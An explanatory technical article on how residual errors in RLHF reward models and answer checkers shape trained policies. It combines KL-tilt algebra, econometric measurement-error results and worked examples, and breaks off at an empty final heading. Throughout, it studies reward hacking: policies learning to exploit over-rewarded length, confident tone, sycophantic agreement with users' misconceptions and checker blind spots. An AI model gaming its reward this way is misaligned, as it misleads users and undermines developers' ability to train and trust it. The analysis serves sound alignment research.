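# What residual reward model errors do to policies trained against them

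## What are reward model errors, and what counts as correcting them partly?

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that gives a numerical score to the output of an AI system. Developers use the scores to train the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This approach suits large language models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. The whole procedure, from the human judgments to the finished model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

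The score is always an imperfect stand-in for what the developers care about. For example, a reward model may give extra points for length whether or not the extra words help anyone. Developers often find and reduce such errors, but they rarely remove all of them. How do the remaining errors affect a system trained against the corrected scores? When does a partial correction improve that system, and when does it merely move the problem or make it worse?

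### From human comparisons to a score

Developers start from a language model that answers prompts passably, usually one they have fine-tuned on answers written by people. They sample several outputs to the same prompt and ask a human labeler which is better. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine outputs at a time for about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded several pairwise comparisons. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

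The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r̂(x, y) for the score of output y to prompt x. The probability that a labeler prefers output A to output B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the labelers' recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the output, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. If labelers pick the longer of two answers more often than its quality warrants, the regression reproduces this bias by putting a positive weight on length.

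Only differences between scores enter the formula, so comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of a score.

### Training a policy on the score

A policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The reference policy is the model from which training starts. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability toward those that scored well. Left to itself this process can wander into strange territory, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which the policy should make as large as possible:

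average of r̂(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it is estimated by sampling outputs from the trained policy and averaging the logarithm of that policy's probability for each output minus the logarithm of the reference policy's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that always gives one particular output, to which the reference policy gave a probability of 1 in 100, has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The measure is asymmetric. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that it grows large when the new model puts much of its probability on outputs to which the reference model gave low probability. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a KL penalty of this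 type.

The KL coefficient, β, sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, so a smaller β allows stronger optimization. Some analyses replace the penalty with a fixed limit on KL divergence, called a KL budget. The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score divided by β. The penalty matters because, beyond some point, quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

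Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no training. It draws n outputs from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that this leaves the underlying model unchanged, yet one can still measure the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the original distribution. If no two outputs tie, the divergence works out to ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16, regardless of the reward model's quality.

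### Checkers and rubrics are stand-ins too

The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and the true reward is an output's real quality by the designers' standard. A learned reward model is only one source of proxy rewards. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a rule-based checker that compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the rewards are often imperfect despite the name. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread an answer's format, and that no set of unit tests covers everything a program might do wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such faults, gives the example of a string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because the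 key has "1/2".

A rubric grader is a language model that judges an output against written criteria, and its grades add up to a reward. Writing the criteria down makes the standard visible, but the weights can still be wrong. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a rubric-based reward model fitted to an AI judge's preferences gave positive weight to sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions), although the written principles behind those preferences discouraged it.

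### Reward error, random and systematic

Reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given prompt and output:

e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the true reward. A positive error means that the scorer overpays the output. With a checker that returns only 0 or 1, the error is +1 for a wrong answer that passes, −1 for a right answer that fails, and otherwise zero.

The definition is harder to apply than to state, because someone has to decide what the true reward is. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a model that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. A passing grade is correct if the designers want correct final answers, but it is a false positive if they want valid reasoning. Preferences raise the same difficulty, because labelers value different things and the designers must choose whose judgment, or what average of judgments, to treat as the true reward.

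Errors also differ in whether they average out with repetition. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that, given the true reward, does not depend on the prompt or the output. A systematic error does depend on them, as when the scorer gives extra reward for a certain keyword. A policy can learn to produce the keyword, but it cannot learn to exploit random errors, because they are equally likely for all outputs with the same true reward.

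Suppose that labelers rate an answer on a numerical scale and that each is off by about one point in a random direction. The average of a hundred independent ratings will be off by only about a tenth of a point, because the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. But if every labeler also adds half a point for a confident tone, that half point stays in the average no matter how many ratings are collected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Labelers also disagree with one another. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and their disagreements could reflect both random slips and honest differences of taste.

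This division is clearer for human labels than for a trained reward model. A trained network normally gives the same output the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores doesn't reduce the error. Lambert's course slides *Lecture 9* list two ways the fitted model can go wrong before any policy trains on it: it may be unable to represent the preferences exactly, or it may overfit its training data. When it overfits, it learns random labeling mistakes as fixed errors in its scores. More labels would have reduced these errors, but they are systematic for a policy trained on the reward model.

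Nor is random error free of cost. Take a checker that passes a share a of wrong answers and fails a share b of right ones, purely by chance. Gupta and Joshi show that its average reward is

a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

If the reward model rewards 10% of wrong answers (a) and fails to reward 20% of right ones (b), right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so the policy gets a weaker signal. Right answers still earn more on average as long as a and b add up to less than 1.

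### Why an equal error on every output drops out

The leading a in that formula is added for right and wrong answers alike, so it has no effect on which policy is best. The same holds for any error that is equal for all outputs to a prompt, even if it varies from prompt to prompt. If a reward model scores every answer to a medical question two points too high, the average reward on medical prompts rises by two points for every policy, because the probabilities of the outputs sum to one. The penalty in the KL-penalized objective does not depend on the reward, so the best policy under that objective stays the best. In best-of-n sampling, all n candidates gain two points and the same one is selected. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm, removes the error when it subtracts the mean reward for a group of outputs to the same prompt from each output's reward.

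Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. They show that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, so it does no harm that human comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the score.

This doesn't hold for a variant of rejection sampling, described by Lambert, in which developers pool the outputs to all prompts, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune on those. Medical answers with two undeserved points would crowd out the others. The argument also covers only adding a constant to the rewards, not multiplying them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by some factor at a fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by that factor. Doubling every score therefore moves the policy further, although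 no ranking changes.

What can steer a policy wrong, then, is error that differs between outputs to the same prompt.

### Three kinds of partial correction

A partial correction removes some, but not all, of a reward model's systematic error, and the residual error is what remains. Corrections can be partial in quite different ways, which a single invented example can show.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points too many per 100 words, 1 point too many for a confident tone, and 1.5 points too many for agreeing with the user. Length, confident tone and agreement are then spurious features, meaning properties that raise the proxy reward but not the true reward. These numbers are made up, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy in five current reward models, though some of the newer ones score long answers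 lower rather than higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, for a significant portion of prompts containing a misconception, public reward models on average score agreeing with the misconception above correcting it.

A user writes, "I'm sure antibiotics will clear up my flu faster, so how long should I take them?" Answer A explains in 100 cautious words that antibiotics do not work against viruses. Answer B pads the same content to 400 words. Answer C, in 200 confident words, agrees with the user and recommends a ten-day course.

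| | True reward | Proxy reward, uncorrected | All errors halved | Length overpayment removed | Errors corrected on A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, corrects the user | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: padded, corrects the user | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C: confident, agrees with the user | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Uniform shrinkage multiplies every error by the same factor between zero and one. If developers could average the flawed score with a perfectly accurate one, for example, they would halve every error. In the table, the padded answer would still score highest, but the harmful one would drop from a close second to last. Real procedures rarely shrink errors so evenly, and uniform shrinkage is mainly useful as an ideal case in which every bias keeps its size relative to the others.

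Component removal takes out one bias and leaves the others at full strength. Lamparth and colleagues call a correction aimed at one feature a single-axis mitigation. In its simplest form, developers use regression to estimate how much a feature such as length contributes to the score, then subtract that contribution. Fein and colleagues instead look for a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates, for example, wordy answers from concise ones, and project it out before the model computes its score. In the table, removing the length bonus makes the scores for A and B exactly right, because length was their only source of error. Answer C keeps its 2.5 undeserved points for tone and agreement and now has the highest score of the three. Subtracting length's entire contribution also removes some deserved reward, because longer answers are sometimes better.

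Local patching corrects errors only on the outputs that someone examined. The examined prompts and outputs form the audit distribution, while the outputs that the trained policy later produces form the policy distribution. Suppose the developers sampled answers from the reference policy, which seldom agrees with a mistaken user, and so saw many answers like A and B but none like C. They label those answers and correct the scores. A test on the same answers will now find no error, but the reward model still scores C 3.5 points too high. The same can happen with checkers. If a programmer adds "0.5" to the accepted forms of "1/2", the checker will still not accept "50%".

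In practice the categories overlap. Lamparth and colleagues estimate a feature's contribution on the audit distribution, so even a correction designed to remove one component everywhere is reliable only on that distribution. Suppose the examined answers all had fewer than 400 words, and the reward model over-rewards length more steeply beyond that. Subtracting 0.5 points per 100 words could then remove the length bias from every answer the developers examined but leave part of it in place for a policy that learns to write 2,000 words.

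## When does error in a measured outcome bias what is learned from it?

Economists faced this question long before anyone trained a language model. When they study how earnings depend on education, for example, they often have only the earnings that people reported to an interviewer. Training on a reward model is similar, because the algorithm has to learn which outputs are good from a faulty measurement of their quality. The econometrics papers cited below are not about reward models, so the parallels are inferences from their results, but the algebra is nearly the same.

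### Random error and error that follows a pattern

Take a regression with one explanatory variable. Let x be a worker's years of education and y the logarithm of the worker's earnings (in regressions, these letters do not stand for a prompt and an output). The fitted slope is Cov(x, y)/Var(x), the covariance of education and earnings divided by the variance of education. Now suppose the survey records y + u, where u is the reporting error. Covariances add, so

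measured slope = Cov(x, y + u)/Var(x) = true slope + Cov(x, u)/Var(x)

The bias, Cov(x, u)/Var(x), is the slope from regressing the error on education. If people overstate their log earnings by 0.01 more for each extra year of schooling, the estimated return to schooling is 0.01 too high, however large the sample.

Even large errors therefore cause no bias if they are unrelated to x. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001), in *Measurement error in survey data*, describe the "classical" assumption used in most discussions of the subject, which is that errors in a variable are uncorrelated with its true value, with the true values of the other variables, and with the errors in measuring those. Under this assumption, errors in the outcome cause no bias. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, notes that they only make the estimate less precise. If the reporting error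 has as much variance as the part of earnings that education leaves unexplained, the standard error of the slope rises by 41%, and it takes twice as many respondents to return it to its original size.

This reassurance applies only to averages. Hausman also simulated quantile regression, which estimates how x shifts a chosen percentile of the outcome. Adding purely random error to the outcome raised the estimated slope at the 10th percentile from 0.01 to 0.28 and lowered the slope at the 90th from 0.80 to 0.37. Best-of-n selection has a similar problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly the result of a lucky error.

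### Survey earnings against payroll records

Whether real errors are classical is an empirical question. For *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (1989), Bound, Brown and colleagues interviewed 418 workers at a large manufacturing company in 1983, returned four years later, and compared the answers with the company's payroll records. They also used a national survey whose respondents' earnings could be looked up in Social Security files.

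In both sources, low earners tended to overstate their earnings and high earners to understate them, so the errors were not classical. For each one-unit increase in true log earnings, the error fell by 0.10 in the company's 1982 data and by 0.17 in its 1986 data. The national figures were 0.19 and 0.14. If u equals −0.17y plus something unrelated to x, every slope shrinks by 17%, but the slopes' relative sizes don't change.

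Errors tied to a particular characteristic change the relative sizes of the estimated effects. In the 1986 data, each year of education raised earnings by 1.8% according to the payroll records and by 2.5% according to the interviews. When Bound and colleagues regressed the error on the workers' characteristics, it rose by 0.8% per year of education, which accounts for the gap almost exactly. In the 1982 data, the error was only weakly related to education, and in the opposite direction. But each year with the company appeared to add 1.1% to earnings in the interviews, instead of the 1.4% in the payroll records, apparently because workers who had been unemployed in 1982 overstated their earnings and tended to be recent hires.

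A correction estimated in one of these years would have been wrong in the other. Developers take the same risk when they estimate a reward model's length bias on one set of outputs and subtract it from the scores of another set.

### When the outcome is yes or no

Error in a yes-or-no outcome cannot be classical. If someone did change jobs, the only possible mistake is to record that they did not, and the reverse holds for someone who stayed. The error is thus always negatively correlated with the truth. Let a be the share of true noes that the data show as yes, and b the share of true yeses that they show as no. The formula is the one that gave a faulty checker's average reward:

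observed rate = a + (1 − a − b) × true rate

Suppose the false positive rate a is 10%, the false negative rate b is 20%, and the true rates of job change in two groups are 30% and 60%. The observed rates are then 31% and 52%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. Any slope in a linear regression likewise shrinks to 0.7 of its true size.

Misclassified outcomes bias logistic regression less predictably. It assumes that rates can approach 0% and 100%, whereas the observed rates stay between 10% and 80%. In simulations by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), which Hausman summarizes, misclassifying as few as 2% of outcomes could bias the estimates significantly. They also fitted a model of job changes that treated a and b as unknowns. They estimated that 6% of stayers were recorded as changers and 31% of changers as stayers, and many of the other coefficients changed substantially.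 Their method requires a + b to be below 1, so that a recorded yes is still evidence of a true yes.

With known error rates, one can solve the formula for the truth:

true rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

This correction works only if the error rates are the same for everyone being compared. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed data on a medical program for high-risk patients, where an algorithm had used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. The false-positive rate was 37% and the false-negative rate 39% among patients outside the program, compared with 64% and 13% among those enrolled. The difference is consistent with closer supervision leading to more spending for the same level of need. Suppose that half of each group truly had high needs. The cost proxy would then flag 49% of the unenrolled patients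 and about 76% of the enrolled. Correcting both figures with the error rates for the whole population, 37% and 38%, gives 48% for the unenrolled, close to the assumed 50%, but an impossible 154% for the enrolled.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore estimate separate error rates for each treatment. They also reweight the data because doctors did not choose patients for treatment at random. They still have to assume that the rates are constant among patients with the same treatment. When the rates are unknown, their method uses the lowest predicted probability of a recorded yes as a, and one minus the highest as b. These estimates are right only if some patients are certain not to have the condition and others are certain to have it.

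Training a policy is also an intervention that changes its outputs, and this may change the checker's error rates. The rates that developers measured on the reference policy's outputs can then no longer be accurate for the trained policy.

### Rater bias in a Bradley-Terry fit

A preference label is another yes-or-no outcome, recording whether the labeler picked response A, so random slips shrink the gaps between fitted scores. If labelers press the wrong button 10% of the time, a response with a true two-point lead gets 80% of the votes instead of 88%, and a reward model that fits those votes gives it a lead of only 1.4 points. A four-point lead shrinks to about two.

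A shared bias does something else. Suppose every labeler judges as if a confident answer A were worth d points more than it is. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B) + d]))

where r is the true reward. The fit cannot separate d from the rest, so the fitted gap is r(A) − r(B) + d. With d equal to 1, a confident answer beats an equally good cautious one 73% of the time, and the reward model ends up scoring it a full point higher.

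The bias can distort scores even if only some labelers have it. If half do, the confident answer gets 62% of the votes and an undeserved lead of 0.47 points. If half are biased toward confidence and half equally against it, the undeserved lead disappears, but a true lead of 1 point still shrinks to 0.8.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress could shift many labelers' judgments in the same direction, and that aggregating their labels would not remove the shift even if they worked independently. Checks on agreement between labelers would not remove it either, because people who share a bias agree with one another. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but does not measure the size of the effect.

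### The policy gradient is a covariance

Training on the fitted score has its own version of the regression formula. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the average reward fastest. To compute it, the algorithm needs to know how each parameter affects the probability of each output. Statisticians call this quantity the score function (it has nothing to do with the reward model's score): the gradient of the logarithm of an output's probability with respect to the parameters. Write it as g. The policy gradient is the average of reward times g over the policy's own outputs. Because the probabilities of all outputs to a prompt must sum to one, g averages zero, and the average product is a covariance:

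policy gradient = Cov(proxy reward, g) = Cov(true reward, g) + Cov(reward error, g)

Here g corresponds to x, the true reward to y, and the reward error to u. The only difference is that there is no division by a variance, which affects the size and weighting of the step but not whether the error contributes to it. Reward error biases a training step if it covaries with a direction in which the policy can move.

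Consider a policy with one adjustable parameter, which sets the probability p of answering in a confident tone. With the usual logistic parameterization, g is 1 − p for a confident answer and −p for a cautious one, and the gradient comes to

p(1 − p) × (average reward of confident answers − average reward of cautious answers)

Suppose confident answers are 0.2 points worse than other answers, but the reward model scores them 1 point too high. If the policy answers confidently half the time (p = 50%), the gradient should be −0.05 but is +0.20, so training makes confident answers more likely when it should make them less likely. If p is one in a thousand, the same error gives a gradient of only 0.0008, because the policy rarely samples confident answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a related result. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize it, whether training increases or decreases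 sycophancy depends on the covariance, under the starting policy, between endorsing the user's belief and the learned reward.

A regression on earnings survey data has a handful of explanatory variables, and an error can easily be unrelated to all of them. This is less likely for a language model, which has billions of parameters and can vary its outputs in many ways. A fixed error that looks random on a test set will still covary with g if the policy can learn to distinguish the outputs the error over-rewards from the rest. Only errors that the reward source draws afresh each time, regardless of the output, are sure to average out.

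At the other extreme, the policy can be the source of the error. In some self-rewarding methods, the policy answers a question many times, and the most common answer serves as the key. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the rewards can be incorrect when the most common answer is wrong. If 60% of the samples agree on a wrong answer and 30% are right, the method rewards the 60% and not the 30%, so 90% of the rewards are incorrect. These errors also favor the answer the policy already gives most often. Tan and colleagues reduce the problem by pooling answers from several models.

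### Correcting a checker's rewards

If a pass-or-fail checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, and these rates are uniform, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.7 × true reward. The constant 0.1 does not affect the expected policy gradient, and the 0.7 shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves this for Dr. GRPO, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) that only subtracts the group's mean reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the noise changes too. By the paper's formula, the scaling factor stays at 0.70 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time but falls to 0.56 on one that it solves a tenth of the time.

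A weaker gradient slows training and, with a KL penalty, can also lower the policy's final success rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noise mostly slows training as long as a + b is below 1, but that above this limit more compute can make the policy worse. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed KL penalty the policy settles at a lower success rate, however long it trains. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by noting that full recovery holds only without the penalty. Shrinking the reward to 0.7 of its size has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the penalty's coefficient, β, by 1.43, which keeps the policy closer to where it started.

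The standard remedy applies the earlier formula to each reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

A pass now earns 1.29 and a fail earns −0.14. Right answers, which pass 80% of the time, earn exactly 1 on average, and wrong answers earn 0. The rewards are also noisier, because the division magnifies their random variation, by a factor that grows without limit as a + b approaches 1.

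Assuming the wrong error rates does little harm if the true rates are uniform. Assuming 5% and 15% leaves the gap between right and wrong answers at 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, which removes a bit more than half of the shrinkage. Assuming 20% and 30% widens the gap to 1.4. In both cases, the error in the constant drops out, and the corrected reward pushes the policy in the right direction, but too weakly or too strongly.

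Error rates that vary with a feature of the output have a different effect. In a hypothetical example, a checker fails 20% of all right answers. It passes 30% of wrong answers that open with a reassuring phrase and 10% of other wrong answers. Half of the policy's answers open with the phrase, and half of the answers in each group are right.

| | Average reward without the phrase | Average reward with the phrase | Undeserved gap |
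|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uncorrected | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Corrected with pooled rates (20% and 20%) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Corrected, noticing half of the phrase's extra false passes | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Corrected with separate, exact rates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without any correction, training teaches the policy to use the phrase. The pooled correction makes this worse at a given β because it enlarges all reward differences by the same factor, including undeserved ones. It cannot change which outputs the checker scores higher. Only a correction that treats the two groups of answers differently can do that, and one that accounts for only half of the difference between the groups removes just a sixth of the gap.

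### Tests of the correction in training

El Mansouri and colleagues first tested their correction on artificial noise with known, uniform rates. They trained small language models on grade-school math problems with Dr. GRPO, flipping rewards at rates of 10% and 20%. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy without the correction and 71.2% with it, against 74.3% with clean rewards. The correction raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 59.8% to 71.0%, five points above its result with clean rewards.

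They suggest that the correction may also act as a form of regularization. A simpler possibility is that it helps by strengthening optimization. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the a in the numerator and reduces the correction to a multiplication by 1.43. A run on clean rewards with a smaller β might have gained from stronger optimization as well. Egashira and colleagues similarly call an earlier method "effectively a change in learning rate". Gupta and Joshi add that some of the performance lost to noise may reflect the training setup, which left out a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit raised the uncorrected result by about six points in a short test.

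In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplication too, so the correction alone should have no effect. El Mansouri and colleagues found little difference in practice, with accuracy of 75.7% without the correction and 75.4% with it. Accuracy reached 77.9% when they also replaced the divisor with an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation.

They then used existing reward models, converting their scores to pass or fail. One of them passed 2% of wrong math answers but failed 39% of right ones, and correcting for these errors raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with a reward model that passed 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside a fifth of the training problems and made wrong answers by altering numbers or inserting bugs in right ones. A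 reward model may pass a policy's own mistakes more or less often than it passes these artificial ones.

Gupta and Joshi describe another method, by Cai and colleagues (2025), that corrects only for false negatives. It estimates their rate during training by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small second model. The method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

Much of the evidence that training tolerates checker errors also comes from random flips. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) drew new errors each time a prompt was repeated, and notes that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that real noise is often systematic, and tested answer keys containing a model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false-negative correction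 failed in that test even when it used the true error rates. The algebra predicts this failure, because when a question's key is wrong, an otherwise accurate checker fails every right answer and passes one particular wrong one, and rescaling the rewards does not change which answer gets the higher reward. Neither correction has yet been tested on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

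## How does a given reward error change the trained policy?

The covariance formula in the last section describes a single training step. For the KL-penalized objective, we can also calculate the exact policy that training reaches if it runs to the optimum. At that optimum, how much it helps to partly correct a reward error depends mostly on the error's size relative to the KL coefficient, β.

### Errors multiply probabilities

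For each prompt x, the policy that maximizes the objective gives output y the probability

reference probability of y × exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of the reference policy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a short proof. For any policy at all, the objective equals

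β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(that policy ‖ tilted policy)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only for the tilted policy.

Now split the proxy reward into the true reward and the error e. Because exp(r + e) is exp(r) × exp(e), the trained policy gives each output a probability proportional to

ideal probability × exp(e/β)

where the ideal policy is the one that the same training would produce from the true reward. If a reward model overpays one output by half a point more than another, the odds between them shift by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by a factor of 148 at β = 0.1.

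Researchers can approximate a tilted policy without training, by sampling many responses from the reference policy and reweighting them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 8,192 responses per prompt.

### When the error is small relative to β

Suppose a correction leaves a share s of the original error, so that every output's error is s × e. If this is small compared with β, exp(s × e/β) is close to 1 + s × e/β. The average of any feature f, such as length or agreement with the user, then differs from its average under the ideal policy by about

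s × Cov(f, e)/β

with the covariance taken over the ideal policy's outputs. Halving the error halves the shift.

The approximation has an exact version. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that training changes the average of f from its value under the reference policy by the covariance of f with exp(r̂/β), divided by the average of exp(r̂/β). The same algebra applies if one starts from the ideal policy and tilts it by the error alone, which gives the formula above when the error is small.

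The researchers also tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of the shift. The public reward models scored agreement higher than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts containing a misconception, based on 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. When the researchers applied best-of-n sampling to a different model's responses, agreement became more common as n grew on the prompts where it had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

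In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers. The correct answer has a true reward of 1, a flattering answer has a true reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy is correct 88.1% of the time. If the reward model scores the flattering answer 0.2 too high, the trained policy is correct 83.2% of the time. Halving that error raises this to 85.8%, which recovers slightly more than half of the lost accuracy.

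The loss in the KL-penalized objective shrinks faster. By the identity in the proof above, a policy's shortfall from the ideal, measured with the true reward, is β times its KL divergence from the ideal policy. For a small error this comes to about

s² × Var(e)/(2β)

so halving the error removes three quarters of the loss. In the example, the loss falls from 0.0051 to 0.0012. The square appears because the ideal policy sits at the top of a smooth hill, where the ground is flat and a small step in any direction costs almost nothing.

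Related results hold for reward models learned from limited data. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a KL penalty, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best objective value grows as 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². Halving the remaining loss then takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. This makes sense if random estimation error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size and the loss depends on the square of that error. The result requires a reference policy that covers the possible outputs well. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the loss by the proxy reward's mean squared error under the trained policy, divided by β, provided that the proxy reward is at least as high as the true reward for every output.

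Most developers, however, use the KL penalty as a precaution and want a high true reward. The average true reward changes by about

s × Cov(r, e)/β

which is the feature formula with the true reward as the feature. There is no square here, so halving a small error recovers only about half of the lost reward. In the example, the true reward falls by 0.049 while the penalized objective falls by only 0.005, because the trained policy also stays closer to the reference policy and so pays a smaller penalty.

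This covariance can also be positive. If the reward model instead scores the correct answer 0.2 too high, the policy is correct 91.7% of the time, more often than the ideal policy. Correcting the error would raise the penalized objective but lower the true reward. The error widens the reward gap between the answers from 1 to 1.2, which has the same effect as lowering β from 0.5 to 0.42. If quality falls after developers remove such an error, they have not necessarily made the reward model worse, and lowering β may restore the quality. The covariance can also change sign when a correction removes one of several biases that had partly offset each other.

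### When the error can reverse the order

Now suppose that the reward model overpays the flattering answer by 1.5, which puts it half a point ahead of the correct one.

| Share of error removed | Overpayment left | Proxy reward, correct minus flattering | Chance of correct answer, β = 0.5 | Chance of correct answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 20% | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
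| Half | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| All | 0 | +1 | 0.88 | nearly 1 |

In the first two rows, training lowers accuracy below the reference policy's 50%, and stronger optimization lowers it further. Stronger optimization starts to help once the correction has removed a third of the error. With half the error removed, the policy trained at β = 0.1 does better than one trained at β = 0.5 on a perfect reward model.

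At β = 0.5, each improvement in the reward model improves the policy moderately. At β = 0.1, most of the benefit comes around the point where the order changes. Removing the first 20% of the error recovers about 15% of the loss in the penalized objective, while removing half recovers 95%.

At β = 0.1, the small-error formula gives a loss of 0.0005 for the full error, but the actual loss is 0.99. The formula uses the error's variance under the ideal policy, which is tiny because that policy gives the flattering answer only about once in 22,000 tries. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that the exact loss depends on the variance under every policy along the path from the trained one to the ideal one. That path includes a policy that gives the two answers equally often, under which the variance is much larger.

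Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. With four draws in the two-answer example, it returns the correct answer 94% of the time if that answer scores higher and 6% of the time if it scores lower. Removing 20% of the error therefore has no effect, because the wrong answer still scores higher, while removing half puts the correct answer ahead and works as well as removing all of it.

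With more than two outputs, one kind of answer can score lower on average but still include the highest-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that rare agreeing responses with very high rewards can make agreement increase under strong optimization even if it decreases under weak optimization. For example, suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user. Of these, 95% score 0 and 5% score 3, for an average of 0.15, while every correcting answer scores 0.5. Training reduces agreement to 48% at β = 2, but raises it to 54% at β = 1 and 89% at β = 0.5.

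The necessary correction also depends on β. The paper derives the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making agreement more common than it was under the reference policy. For these numbers, the formula gives no penalty at β = 2, 0.17 points at β = 1 and 1.03 points at β = 0.5. A penalty that developers tuned in a cautious training run (high β) can therefore be far too small for a more aggressive one (low β), even with the same reward model.

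Dandapanthula and colleagues had a Qwen model answer trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. They restricted the model to two answers, the correct one and the user's. For the proxy reward, they used the same model as a judge, prompted to reward agreement. They computed the tilted policy exactly at β = 0.25 (4 in the paper's inverse notation), and the share of wrong answers rose from 3.1% to 37.7%.

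They then replaced the judge's score with the true reward on each answer they had a label for. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the tilted policy was still wrong more than 33% of the time. About 97% of the labels had gone to correct answers, so most of the wrong answers that the judge had scored too highly kept their scores. This local patching made the judge accurate on nearly everything the original model was likely to produce, but it did little to improve the policy trained against the judge.

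### What a small average error guarantees

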